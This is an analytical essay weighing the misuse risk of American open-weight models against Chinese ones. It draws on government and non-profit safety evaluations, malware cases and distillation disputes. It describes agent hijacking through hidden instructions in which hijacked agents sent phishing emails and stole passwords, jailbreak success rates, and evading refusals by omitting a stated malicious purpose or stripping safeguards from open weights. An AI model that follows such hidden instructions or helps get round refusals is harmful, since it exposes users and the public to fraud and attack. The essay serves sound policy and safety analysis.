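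Adopting an American model might also protect an organisation from attacks on the model. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document, and the victim's AI agent follows them. NIST reports that agents using DeepSeek R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents using leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. This difference may not last. Publicly known attacks never hijacked the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in CAISI's tests, although closed American models resisted for longer when CAISI developed attacks for each model.

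### How well do the safeguards compare?

In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. A jailbreak is a way of wording a prompt so that the model doesn't refuse. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models evaluated. The evaluation also covered four American models: gpt-oss and the closed models GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4.

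The NIST announcement is openly promotional and includes a statement from the Commerce Secretary that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. That is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere, but favourable wording alone would not explain the gap between 8% and 94%. A more important limitation is that the American figure does not isolate gpt-oss, the only open model among the four.

The results for GLM-5.2 in July 2026 were mixed. CAISI gave it 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The testers also tried 30 public jailbreaks and used the most effective one for each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, with or without the jailbreak, and the jailbreak often made its answers less detailed.

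CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, with up to 300 turns for each. None of the tasks stated a criminal purpose, and the model never refused. It answered sensitive biology questions in more detail than the American models did, but less often than the other Chinese models in the test.

SaferAI, an AI safety non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test with it. SaferAI also found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in capability.

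SaferAI found no refusals, whereas CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious requests. The findings probably differ because GLM-5.2 reacts to a stated bad purpose much more than to the technical work itself. An attacker can get around that by leaving out the purpose.

Both comparisons were with closed American models, and CAISI left their outer filters on, an advantage that an open release would lose. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested how models handle hacking tasks with both legitimate and harmful uses. The closed models' runs ended in 5,614 refusals, of which 28 came from the models themselves and 5,586 (99.5%) came from the provider's filters or from the provider switching the user to another model.

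If OpenAI or Anthropic published the weights of those models, anyone could run them without the filters, and nearly all these refusals would disappear. The models might refuse more often if the filters didn't catch the requests first, so the figure doesn't show that they lack safeguards of their own. But it does mean that the good behaviour of a closed American service is weak evidence of how an American open model would behave.

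Even closed American models can lack strong safeguards. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### The case for safer American models

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that American open releases can make the world safer. He accepts that users can often remove an open model's safeguards and that nobody can recall it. But he expects that if the United States stopped releasing open models, people around the world would keep using Chinese ones, and malicious actors would be able to download more dangerous models.

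Hedlin thinks the United States is best placed to do better, since it leads in safety research and has an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity. American developers could work out how to remove dangerous skills from open models and build safeguards that are hard to strip out. They could spread these methods through their own releases and share them with China, much as the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. He thinks closed models can't replace the Chinese open ones, because many users want a cheap model they can modify and run themselves.

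Hedlin also expects diplomatic benefits. If the United States and China both published leading open models, they would be making comparable promises by agreeing on safety rules. If the United States had no such models, China might see an American proposal as an attempt to hold back its industry. To encourage leading American open models, he proposes that the government commit tens of billions of dollars in advance to developers whose open models meet set standards for performance and safety, and that federal agencies prefer secure American open models that suit their work. He also wants closed developers to consider selling American open developers the right to train on their models' outputs.

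A determined attacker will choose the least guarded model that is good enough, or remove the safeguards from a better one. People who have downloaded GLM-5.2 can keep using it after a safer American model is published. The American model can therefore reduce misuse only among people who would have used a Chinese model, switch to the American one, and give up when it refuses.

CAISI's 2025 figures give a rough idea of how large that effect could be. If 100 people each sent a malicious request to DeepSeek R1-0528 using a common jailbreak, about 94 would get a response. If 40 of them moved to a model that responds only 8% of the time, the total would fall to about 60. This assumes that none of those 40 goes back to DeepSeek after a refusal, and people with a serious plan are the most likely to go back.

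Someone who wants help with a scam or a fake image may use whatever model is on their phone and never learn how to remove its refusals. For this kind of casual misuse, an American release could prevent more harm than it adds if it displaces a Chinese model with weaker refusals. The displacement would probably make no difference to a terrorist group trying to make a pathogen.

Hedlin's proposal to remove dangerous skills from models is better suited to stopping determined attackers than his hope of winning users, because an attacker can't recover a missing skill just by removing refusals. But it would work only if the other leading open models lacked the skill too. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, has already tried to remove dangerous skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the model still scored well on hacking tests. Sharing better removal methods with Chinese developers could therefore do more to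 stop serious attackers than winning users from them.

### Malware that used open models

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malware called LAMEHUG that attackers had emailed to Ukrainian government bodies. Once on a victim's computer, it sent written instructions to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct through Hugging Face's online service. The model turned these into commands, which the malware ran to collect details of the computer and look for documents. CERT-UA linked LAMEHUG with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence.

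The following month the security company ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, which it described as the first AI-powered ransomware. PromptLock used gpt-oss-20b to write scripts that searched, copied and encrypted a victim's files. Researchers at New York University then explained that it was their own research prototype, which they had uploaded to a malware-checking site during testing. ESET had not seen anyone use it in an attack.

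LAMEHUG is a case of real misuse involving a Chinese model, while PromptLock only demonstrates what someone could do with an American one, so the two don't count as one incident for each country.

LAMEHUG offers some evidence of how attackers choose models. The group behind it had the resources of a state, yet it used Qwen2.5-Coder, a modest programming model that was eight months old and hosted by another company. DeepSeek's much stronger R1 had been available since January. The group presumably chose Qwen2.5-Coder because it was good enough for simple commands and easy to reach. This suggests that convenience can matter more than a high score and that attackers don't always move to the best open model, so a small improvement in the best open model may not change what they do.

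Neither case can establish that releasing a model caused harm. To show that Qwen's release made a difference, an investigator would have to know what APT28 would have done without Qwen. The group could have used another model or written the commands into the malware by hand, as hackers had done for decades. An investigator would face the same problem if the malware had used an American model.

Known cases are also a biased sample. Investigators could identify the model LAMEHUG used because the malware contacted an outside service. An attacker who uses a model on his own computer to write malware, then sends out only the finished program, may leave no trace of the model. And if most of the open models in use are Chinese, most incidents would probably involve Chinese models even if attackers had no preference. A useful comparison would need the number of incidents relative to how much people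 use each model, and some evidence of what the attackers would have used instead.

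## Do the Chinese releases depend on what American labs do?

Chinese developers appear to have learned a lot from closed American models, and several train on American chips. There is much less evidence that they depend on American open releases. An American open release would be riskier than a comparison with Chinese models suggests only if Chinese developers depended on such releases. Whether Chinese companies keep publishing their best weights depends mostly on the companies themselves and the Chinese government.

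Suppose the best Chinese open model scores 50 on some dangerous skill, and an American company is about to publish one that scores 45. The American model adds nothing to what attackers can do that day, however the Chinese developer got to 50. But if 10 of those points came from earlier American open releases, those releases added more risk than a comparison of scores at the time would have shown. If Chinese developers learn from the new model, or publish a better one sooner because of it, attackers will be able to download a stronger model next year. That later increase is part of the new model's marginal risk, although a comparison of scores on release day leaves it out.

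### Building on each other's models

Many Chinese developers started with Meta's Llama, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. The design of DeepSeek's first general language model largely follows Llama's, according to DeepSeek's January 2024 paper on the model. A developer that borrows a design avoids some trial and error but still has to pay for the training.

A year later DeepSeek used Llama's weights as well. Alongside R1, it published six smaller models trained on R1's answers, two made from Llama and four from Alibaba's Qwen. The two Llama versions could not have existed without Meta's releases, but attackers would have lost little without those two models, because Qwen served the same purpose.

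During 2025 the best Chinese open models pulled ahead of the American ones, so Chinese developers had less to gain from American weights. Developers elsewhere began building on Chinese models instead. Nvidia built its OpenReasoning-Nemotron models on Qwen2.5 in July 2025. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, was a version of DeepSeek V3. Singapore's national model, Sea-Lion, uses Qwen. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report more than 100,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face.

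An American company that retrains a Chinese model and publishes the result adds only the capability gained from retraining, since most of the new model's capability was already available in the Chinese one.

### Copying from closed models

The more serious claim is that Chinese developers copy closed American models through distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. American companies object when a competitor does it with their models without permission.

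In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of doing this on an industrial scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic alleges that the three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, breaking its terms of service and its rules on which regions may use Claude. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, places the accusation in a long-running dispute over where standard industry practice ends and fraud begins.

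The numbers had grown by September, when Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation and attributed them to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. OpenAI has made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot.

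All these figures come from companies that compete with the ones they accuse. Even if the figures are right, they measure only how often someone queried the models, not how much the Chinese models improved as a result.

That July, the Trump administration also accused Moonshot of distilling American models, shortly before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reports that Moonshot denied the accusation and that several AI researchers doubted it was technically plausible. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that Kimi K3's gains came from its own changes to the model's architecture. The administration also said that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips in violation of export restrictions, according to the technology news site KrASIA.

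In the autumn, American companies made distillation harder and some Chinese developers then slowed down, which is better evidence of dependence than the accusations are. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing a conversation's history, a method for drawing out the model's reasoning. In late November, people familiar with Z.AI and Moonshot told Reuters that such safeguards had slowed both companies (report carried by The Business Times). Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month and missed the date partly because of them.

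If a company falls behind schedule when it loses access to Claude, it was probably getting something valuable from Claude. But the sources are anonymous, and a company that misses a deadline may prefer to blame outside causes. Chinese developers were short of computing power at the time, which could also have caused delays. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* estimates that further limits on distillation could widen the gap between the best American models and Chinese ones from 3–6 months to 9 months. On that estimate, distillation accounts for part of the Chinese models' capability, but far from all of it.

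The Chinese releases depend in this way on closed American models. If 10 of the Chinese model's 50 points came from Claude, it would have those points whether or not OpenAI had published gpt-oss or Amazon had published Ergo. An American company deciding whether to release its weights can therefore count all 50 points in the baseline. The distillation allegations are a reason for Anthropic and OpenAI to guard their services better, but have little bearing on the marginal risk of an open release.

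Chinese releases could come to depend on American open-weight models. One of Reuters' sources said that Moonshot had begun to distil models from Google and Meta as it became harder to get data from Anthropic and OpenAI. The source did not name the models. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October. If Moonshot is distilling that model, an American open release is helping to train Moonshot's next Kimi model.

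Meta couldn't do much to stop Moonshot from training a model on Muse Spark Open's output, because it can't ban accounts or limit the number of questions when others run an open model themselves. With the weights, a company can also see the probability the model gave each possible next word, and a new model can learn more from those probabilities than from the finished text. Moonshot might not gain much, because Muse Spark Open was weaker than Kimi K3 at programming. But as closed models become harder to copy, American open models become relatively more useful for training other models, particularly if they excel at something the Chinese models do badly.

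### Did American releases provoke Chinese ones?

An American open release might also push Chinese companies to publish more, or sooner, to keep their users. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it.

The clearest account of why a Chinese developer opened its models comes from Li Zixuan, director of product at Z.AI (also called Zhipu), who credits another Chinese company. Z.AI kept its flagship model closed in 2024. In an interview cited by Cheung and Wang, Li said that DeepSeek's release of R1 changed the leadership's mind because it showed that a company could become famous by giving a model away and still earn money selling access to it. Li added that Americans would not accept a Chinese company's closed service, so Z.AI had to be open to enter the American market.

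Other explanations also have little to do with American open models. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) lists five motives, including prestige, influence abroad and a wish to undercut the revenue of closed American companies. Chinese companies are also short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that China has only 5% of America's computing power. A company with few chips has trouble serving customers while it trains its next model, but if it publishes the weights, others can run the model for those customers. These are analysts' interpretations, but they suggest that Chinese companies would have had reasons to publish even if no American company had.

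The timing of the 2025 releases does not point to an American cause either. Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 came out in July, before gpt-oss. OpenAI had announced months earlier that an open model was coming, so Moonshot and Z.AI may have wanted to publish first, but nobody at either company appears to have said so.

The timing in autumn 2026 is just as hard to interpret. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro about three weeks after Meta released Muse Spark Open, possibly in response, but it also had a reason to hurry that was unrelated to Meta. On 16 October, the day after Meta's release, China proposed export controls on large models that would exempt any already in the public domain. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that this gave Chinese companies a reason to publish before the rules became final, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is large enough for the proposed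 controls to cover it.

The evidence that Chinese releases provoked American ones is stronger. When Meta released Muse Glimmer in August, Mark Zuckerberg published a post urging policymakers to help American open models lead, and complained that looser rules on training data gave foreign developers an advantage. Hedlin's case for American open releases also starts from the popularity of Chinese ones. If American companies are mostly responding to Chinese releases, those Chinese models would have existed anyway, so in this respect they are a sound baseline for measuring the marginal risk of American models.

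### Will China keep publishing its best models?

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", as The Wire China (2026) reports. Many commentators took this as a promise that the releases would continue.

*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that they overlooked part of Xi's speech. Xi presented four views on AI. The first called for openness, and the second called for more awareness of risk and for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, concludes that Beijing wants both openness and security but hasn't yet decided how to balance them. Beijing could stop companies from publishing weights at any time. It did not stop DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so officials evidently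 did not consider those models an unacceptable risk.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change officials' minds, because anyone trying to reach large numbers of people online in China has to pass identity checks and surveillance. He thinks a threat of cyberattacks on Chinese targets might. Even then, officials would have to see a marginal risk to China, which means believing that some group has the skill, computing power and motive to attack it and lacks only a better open model. A demonstration that a model could help make a pathogen might also alarm officials, though they could respond by requiring companies to filter training data instead of banning open releases.

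He also suggests that Beijing may be content to wait before restricting releases. Chinese models are about six months behind the best American ones, so officials can expect any extraordinary danger to appear in the United States first, which would give them time to block the next Chinese release. If he is right, the future Chinese baseline depends on American labs, because an accident with a closed American model could lead China to stop publishing model weights.

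Others expect Beijing to restrict more capable models more tightly. Cheung and Wang describe proposals from Chinese legal scholars under which companies could publish basic models freely, would need a security review for the most advanced ones, and would have to keep the most sensitive ones in China. A senior engineer at Z.AI told them that publishing large models changes little at present, because most people don't have the computing power to use them dangerously and the United States already has better ones.

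The government had begun considering limits before Xi spoke. Reuters reported in July that officials had discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The October proposal went further. It would require a licence to export the core technology of a model, including its weights, if the model meets any one of three conditions, as Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) sets out:

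- its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten on certain measures when the company exports it

According to ChinaTalk, no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the first threshold, and the largest training runs had reached about a fifth of it. Four Chinese models had passed the second, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. The third is vague because the draft doesn't specify whose rankings count, and it could cover most of the leading Chinese open models.

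The draft is less strict on open models than these thresholds suggest. China's commerce ministry said companies exporting open-source technology could get a licence automatically once they register, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. But Akin describes automatic licences only for the technologies the draft restricts. A separate list bans some exports, including AI that can generate and disguise malicious code well enough to attack critical infrastructure or core government systems. A company might therefore be able to publish a very large model but not one that is very good at hacking. The draft leaves unclear how officials would decide whether an ordinary programming model falls under the ban.

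The rules were still a proposal in early December, according to *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. But companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October.

Some Chinese developers have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before publishing it in November, much as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. They link this to the October proposal. The proposal can't be the only reason for the caution, since Z.AI had already held back GLM-5.3 for a safety review in August. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models would soon be good enough at hacking, and then at biology, to do real harm.

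Alibaba sold the strongest model in its Qwen 3.6 series only through its own service, then published the weights of Qwen 3.8 Max, and in November announced its newest flagship without weights. Webster thinks the Qwen 3.6 decision was probably commercial, because Alibaba has a large cloud business and earns more when customers use its servers. ByteDance has kept its main models closed throughout. Moonshot's staff disagree about openness, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*. A Chinese company could therefore stop publishing weights for business reasons, without an order from Beijing.

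None of this affects GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and the other models that people have already downloaded, since nobody can recall them. An American developer can therefore include those models in the baseline. But it can't assume that the baseline will keep rising as it did in 2026, so a release planned for mid-2027 needs a new comparison with the models available then.

### What could the United States take away?

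In July 2026 the White House was reportedly considering adding Chinese AI companies to the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. According to GZERO Media, this would likely cut off American access to the Chinese companies' models unless the government granted a licence.

Existing law probably would not allow the government to control the weights themselves. According to Cheung and Wang, a January 2025 rule would have required licences for the weights of advanced closed models but not for published weights, and the government withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect. Jason Corso, a professor of AI at the University of Michigan, told Nikkei Asia that banning the use of Chinese models would be the most straightforward option because removing them from the internet is so hard.

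A ban could stop American cloud companies from running Chinese models for customers and American websites from offering the model files. That would inconvenience attackers who have no suitable hardware. The group behind the LAMEHUG malware, for instance, used Qwen through Hugging Face's online service and would have had to find another host. But a ban could not delete copies people already have, or remove the files from sites in China and other countries.

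Criminals are also the people least likely to obey a ban. In October, according to Ding and Anderson, the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. A ban would hurt law-abiding defenders more. If one had been in force, Hugging Face could not legally have used GLM-5.2 to investigate the previous summer's break-in.

More than 20 companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, wrote to the administration on 24 July to oppose restrictions, arguing that a ban would weaken competition and leave a few providers in control of critical technology. Microsoft and Nvidia also have a commercial interest, since open models create demand for cloud services and chips. GZERO Media identifies Anthropic as the only major AI company that declined to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later that developers lose all control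 over a model once they publish its weights, which is also why a ban would do little about existing models.

The American government had not put the Chinese companies on the Entity List by mid-October, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou. They describe narrower measures instead: technical defences against distillation, bans on government purchases, and efforts to strengthen American open models. American media reported in August that the administration had also left open models out of its voluntary safety reviews of advanced AI.

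Since 19 November, the United States has required data centres abroad to have a licence to give Chinese companies access to large numbers of advanced American chips. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100s. Moonshot trains its models mostly on rented computers abroad. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that losing access to them entirely could lengthen the gap between its major releases from six months to a year or more, and that Kimi K4 might not appear until the middle of 2027. Z.AI's GLM-5.5 could also be delayed into 2027.

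Limits on chips and distillation can slow the development of future Chinese models. A ban on using Chinese models in the United States would not do so directly. Washington therefore has more power over how good the Chinese open models of 2027 will be than over who can use those released in 2026.

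## What changes if American open models take the lead?

An American open model that is better at something dangerous than every Chinese one gives attackers a capability they could not download before. Its developer can no longer point to stronger Chinese models as evidence that the release adds no risk. The added risk may still be small if a Chinese developer is about to publish an equally good model. Many American politicians and policy analysts want American open models to beat the Chinese ones. If that happens, they will need another reason to think the releases are safe.

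### Four cases

One measure of the misuse risk a leading model adds is how much earlier attackers get its capabilities. If an equally capable Chinese model would have come out two months later, the American release gives attackers two months of early access.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best Chinese open model scores 100 on a test of some dangerous skill, and that the best Chinese score rises by 2 points a month.

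| Case | American release scores | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|
| China ahead | 95 | Nothing |
| Parity | 100 | Nothing |
| America ahead | 104 | The same capability two months early |
| China stops publishing at 100 | 104 | 4 points, until another developer publishes a model that good |

While Chinese open models are ahead, a new American one adds no capability on the day it comes out. It could still add risk by running on cheaper hardware or by helping Chinese developers improve their next model.

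Parity is hard to establish because test scores are imprecise. An American model that seems as capable as the Chinese one might be 3 points ahead, which would give attackers six weeks of early access. Amazon's Ergo, which has no published hacking score, could have an undetected lead like this.

Until about July 2024, America led in open models. Meta's Llama models were the best that anyone could download, so Meta could not have defended releasing them by pointing to stronger Chinese models.

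Early access leads to harm only if the new model is good enough to make the harm feasible. The next table shows when attackers would first have an open model that good, in months from the American release at 104. The last column assumes that Chinese developers learn from the American model and start gaining 2.5 points a month.

| Serious harm becomes feasible at | No American release | American release at 104 | Same release, faster Chinese progress |
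|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | Month 1 | Month 0 | Month 0 |
| 110 | Month 5 | Month 5 | Month 4 |
| 120 | Month 10 | Month 10 | Month 8 |

If the threshold for harm is 102, the release brings the harm forward by one month. If the threshold is 110, the American model can't enable the harm by itself, and the release brings it forward only if it speeds up Chinese progress. The effect of that speedup grows with time, so a release that teaches Chinese developers something could do more harm by speeding up their progress than by providing early access.

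It would also be easy to miss. With faster progress, a Chinese model reaches 104 after about seven weeks. Anyone who later compared the release dates would conclude that attackers had gained seven weeks, even though they would have waited two months without the American release.

If Chinese companies stop publishing at 100, their existing models stay in circulation, so an American model at 95 still adds nothing. One at 104 adds much more than it would if Chinese companies had kept publishing. Suppose the next best developer, perhaps a European one, has a model at 90 and also gains 2 points a month. Without the American model, attackers would have waited seven months for a model at 104, and a harm that becomes feasible at 102 would arrive six months early instead of one.

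Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* argues that if Chinese open-model releases stopped, Western companies that build on those models would have products that kept working but fell behind. Attackers would be in the same position until someone else published a better model.

China does not look likely to stop releasing open models entirely any time soon. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads Beijing's draft export controls as a sign that it could cut off the supply, though it isn't doing so now. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, far above the proposed threshold of 2 trillion, so the controls could apply to more models over time. Companies might still get licences automatically for open releases.

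A slowdown in Chinese progress would have a similar but smaller effect. If American chip controls cut that progress to 1 point a month, an American release at 104 would give attackers four months of early access instead of two. The controls would have delayed when attackers could get that capability from China, and the American release would cancel the delay. This matters for policy because a congressional report of November 2026 recommends both chip controls and more American open models (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*).

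### What the illustration leaves out

Nobody knows exactly how good a model has to be before it makes a serious attack feasible. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 120. A release at 104 then has a one-in-five chance of crossing it, and if it does, it brings the harm forward by one month on average. Averaged over all possible thresholds, the release brings the harm forward by about six days.

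A release at 108 has a two in five chance of crossing the threshold and brings the harm forward by two months on average when it does, so the overall average is 24 days. Doubling the lead quadruples the expected effect, because it doubles both the chance of crossing the threshold and the time gained. A small lead is much less risky than a large one, unless there is reason to think the threshold is just above what Chinese models can already do.

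A developer would have to repeat the calculation for each dangerous skill. The same American model could be at 95 in hacking and 104 in biology, and Chinese models might be improving quickly in one and hardly at all in the other. The consequences of a month's early access also differ by skill. It might give criminals who break into company networks another month of thefts, but it could matter to a group trying to make a pathogen only if the group happened to be ready to use the model that month.

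Real progress is uneven too. The best score by a Chinese open model on ExploitBench rose in three jumps between June and November 2026. An American model released a week before one of these jumps gives attackers new capabilities a week earlier than Chinese models would, while one released just after a jump might give them those capabilities months earlier.

The illustration also leaves out defenders. New capabilities usually appear first in closed models, which security teams can use to find and fix flaws before attackers get an equally capable open model. If defenders normally have four months to do this and an American open release gives attackers the capability two months early, defenders have only two. That would be a serious loss if they need three months to fix the most important flaws, but not if they need only one month.

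Some defenders would gain from the release, because closed models refuse to help with some of their work, as Hugging Face found when it investigated its break-in. Whether defenders gain more than attackers depends on who makes better use of the new model. An organisation that rarely installs security updates gets little protection from a model that finds flaws faster.

### The case for competing

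The congressional report came from Republicans on the House Homeland Security Committee and from the House select committee on China. Uren summarises its evidence that American companies depend on Chinese open models. In August 2026, 60% of American requests on OpenRouter, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5. Uren finds the report vague about the security risks of using Chinese models, and thinks the larger danger is that cheap, adequate Chinese models will outcompete American AI companies.

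Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the select committee, also wants the United States to lead in open-source AI so that China does not become "the world's AI producer". Williams (2026) warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), that America's frontier-model strategy could be losing ground to a cheaper open alternative.

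Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues for outcompeting Chinese models instead of banning them. It compares a ban to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices and reduced choice at home while Chinese cars took over markets elsewhere. It predicts that people around the world will adopt American open models if the models are "on par with or better than the best Chinese models". It accepts that open models lack the guardrails of closed ones, but argues that those guardrails can also hinder people trying to fix security flaws.

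Brookings treats American models that are "on par" with Chinese ones and those that are "better" as equally good for winning users. The difference matters for misuse, because an American model gives attackers new capability only if it is better than the best Chinese model in dangerous skills.

The most detailed plan is the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026). The leading American AI companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security, including against distillation by Chinese developers. The institute proposes that companies claiming this protection should in return have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. American open releases are currently voluntary and irregular, so developers can't plan around them.

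American open models would have to be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish. The Manhattan Institute's *New Policy Memo*, a summary of the plan, says American companies can compete with Chinese ones and still protect their intellectual property, but only within a narrow zone.

Concern about misuse makes the zone narrower still. If a single score measured both usefulness and danger, and the Chinese model scored 100, an American model would have to score exactly 100 to be competitive without adding dangerous capability. An evaluator could still approve a model that scored 104 on the grounds that serious harm starts at 110, but that would be a judgement about absolute risk, which doesn't depend on what Chinese developers have published.

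A fixed schedule adds another difficulty. A company that plans to match China in six months has to aim for 112 in the illustration. If Chinese progress slows to 1 point a month, the best Chinese model will be at 106 when the American one comes out, and attackers will get the American model's capabilities six months before a Chinese model offers them. The evaluation would therefore have to be done shortly before the release and compare the American model with the Chinese models available then.

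A commentary in Tech Policy Press argues that the US government should review the risks of open models as it does those of closed ones. Such a review would also have to test what a model can do without its refusals. The usual objection to reviewing open models, that users can remove their safety controls, applies only to tests of those controls.

American open models may not need the highest score to achieve much of what their advocates want. The Manhattan Institute thinks Chinese models win today largely on price, and the three companies in the congressional report said they choose models on cost, speed and flexibility as well as performance. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, Nvidia's industry letter of July 2026, says American leadership will depend on a strong open ecosystem, not on one frontier model. An American model slightly weaker than Kimi but cheap and regularly updated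 could win many of these customers. Low prices would also help attackers, but mainly those who need many attempts.

### Leading only in harmless skills

Some advocates want American open models to be the most capable, but not in every skill. Hindustan Times' *How to Beat China and Make AI Safe*, an opinion piece, urges the United States to build the world's most capable open-weight model and remove its dangerous capabilities before release. Businesses would switch to it from Chinese models, and it would give attackers nothing they couldn't already get.

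The results that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo show that strength in one area does not guarantee strength in another. FMR-Bench and DeepSWE test software engineering, while AutomationBench-AA and Terminal-Bench Science test other multi-step work.

| Test | Best closed model shown | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMR-Bench | 85.3 | 58.6 | 65.4 | 55.3 | 40.8 |
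| DeepSWE | 71.3 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 69.2 | 60.1 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 69.5 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 47.3 | 45.6 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 67.9 | 35.7 | 21.3 | 6.3 | 9.0 |

Ergo beats Kimi by 6.8 points on Amazon's own software tasks but trails it by 14.4 points on the science test. If these figures are right, an American open model can lead in commercially valuable work and still be well behind a Chinese one at science. However, none of the four tests measures a dangerous skill, and Amazon itself ran the models on FMR-Bench, where Ergo leads.

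Separating useful skills from dangerous ones is probably easier in biology than in hacking. Few companies need a model that knows how to grow a pathogen, and a developer can try to leave documents that explain it out of the training data. But OpenAI's attempt to do this with gpt-oss had no visible effect.

Hacking overlaps much more with ordinary programming, since a model that can find faults to fix can also find ones to exploit. Moonshot only partly succeeded in removing hacking skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro. An American developer that did the same might reduce its model's lead in hacking without eliminating it, and would also make the model less useful to defenders.

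The opinion piece also calls for the American model to resist jailbreaks, but this resistance would not stop an attacker who retrains the model. The plan therefore depends on the skill really being absent from the weights, which a developer can check only by trying hard to restore it.

Like Hedlin, Sequoia Capital wants closed developers to sell other companies the right to train on their models' outputs, but it adds that the developers could impose a delay and withhold the most sensitive biological and hacking skills. The buyers could then publish stronger open models without having copied those skills directly, although a model that becomes much better at programming may also become better at hacking.

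### Releasing older closed models

American companies already have closed models that are better than the best Chinese open ones, so they could take the lead in open models at once by publishing those weights. The size of their lead would depend on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Townhall's *America Won't Win the AI Race by Closing Itself Off* (2026) cites Georgia Tech research that found open models catch up in about 13 weeks, down from 27 a year earlier. Other estimates are longer. Mozilla puts the lag at about four months, and UK AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months in hacking.

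An American company that published its best closed model as soon as it was finished could therefore give attackers roughly three to seven months of early access. In the illustration, that would be a release at 106 to 114. Most of the companies that publish open models, such as Amazon and Thinking Machines, have much less room to overshoot because their best models are not as good as OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

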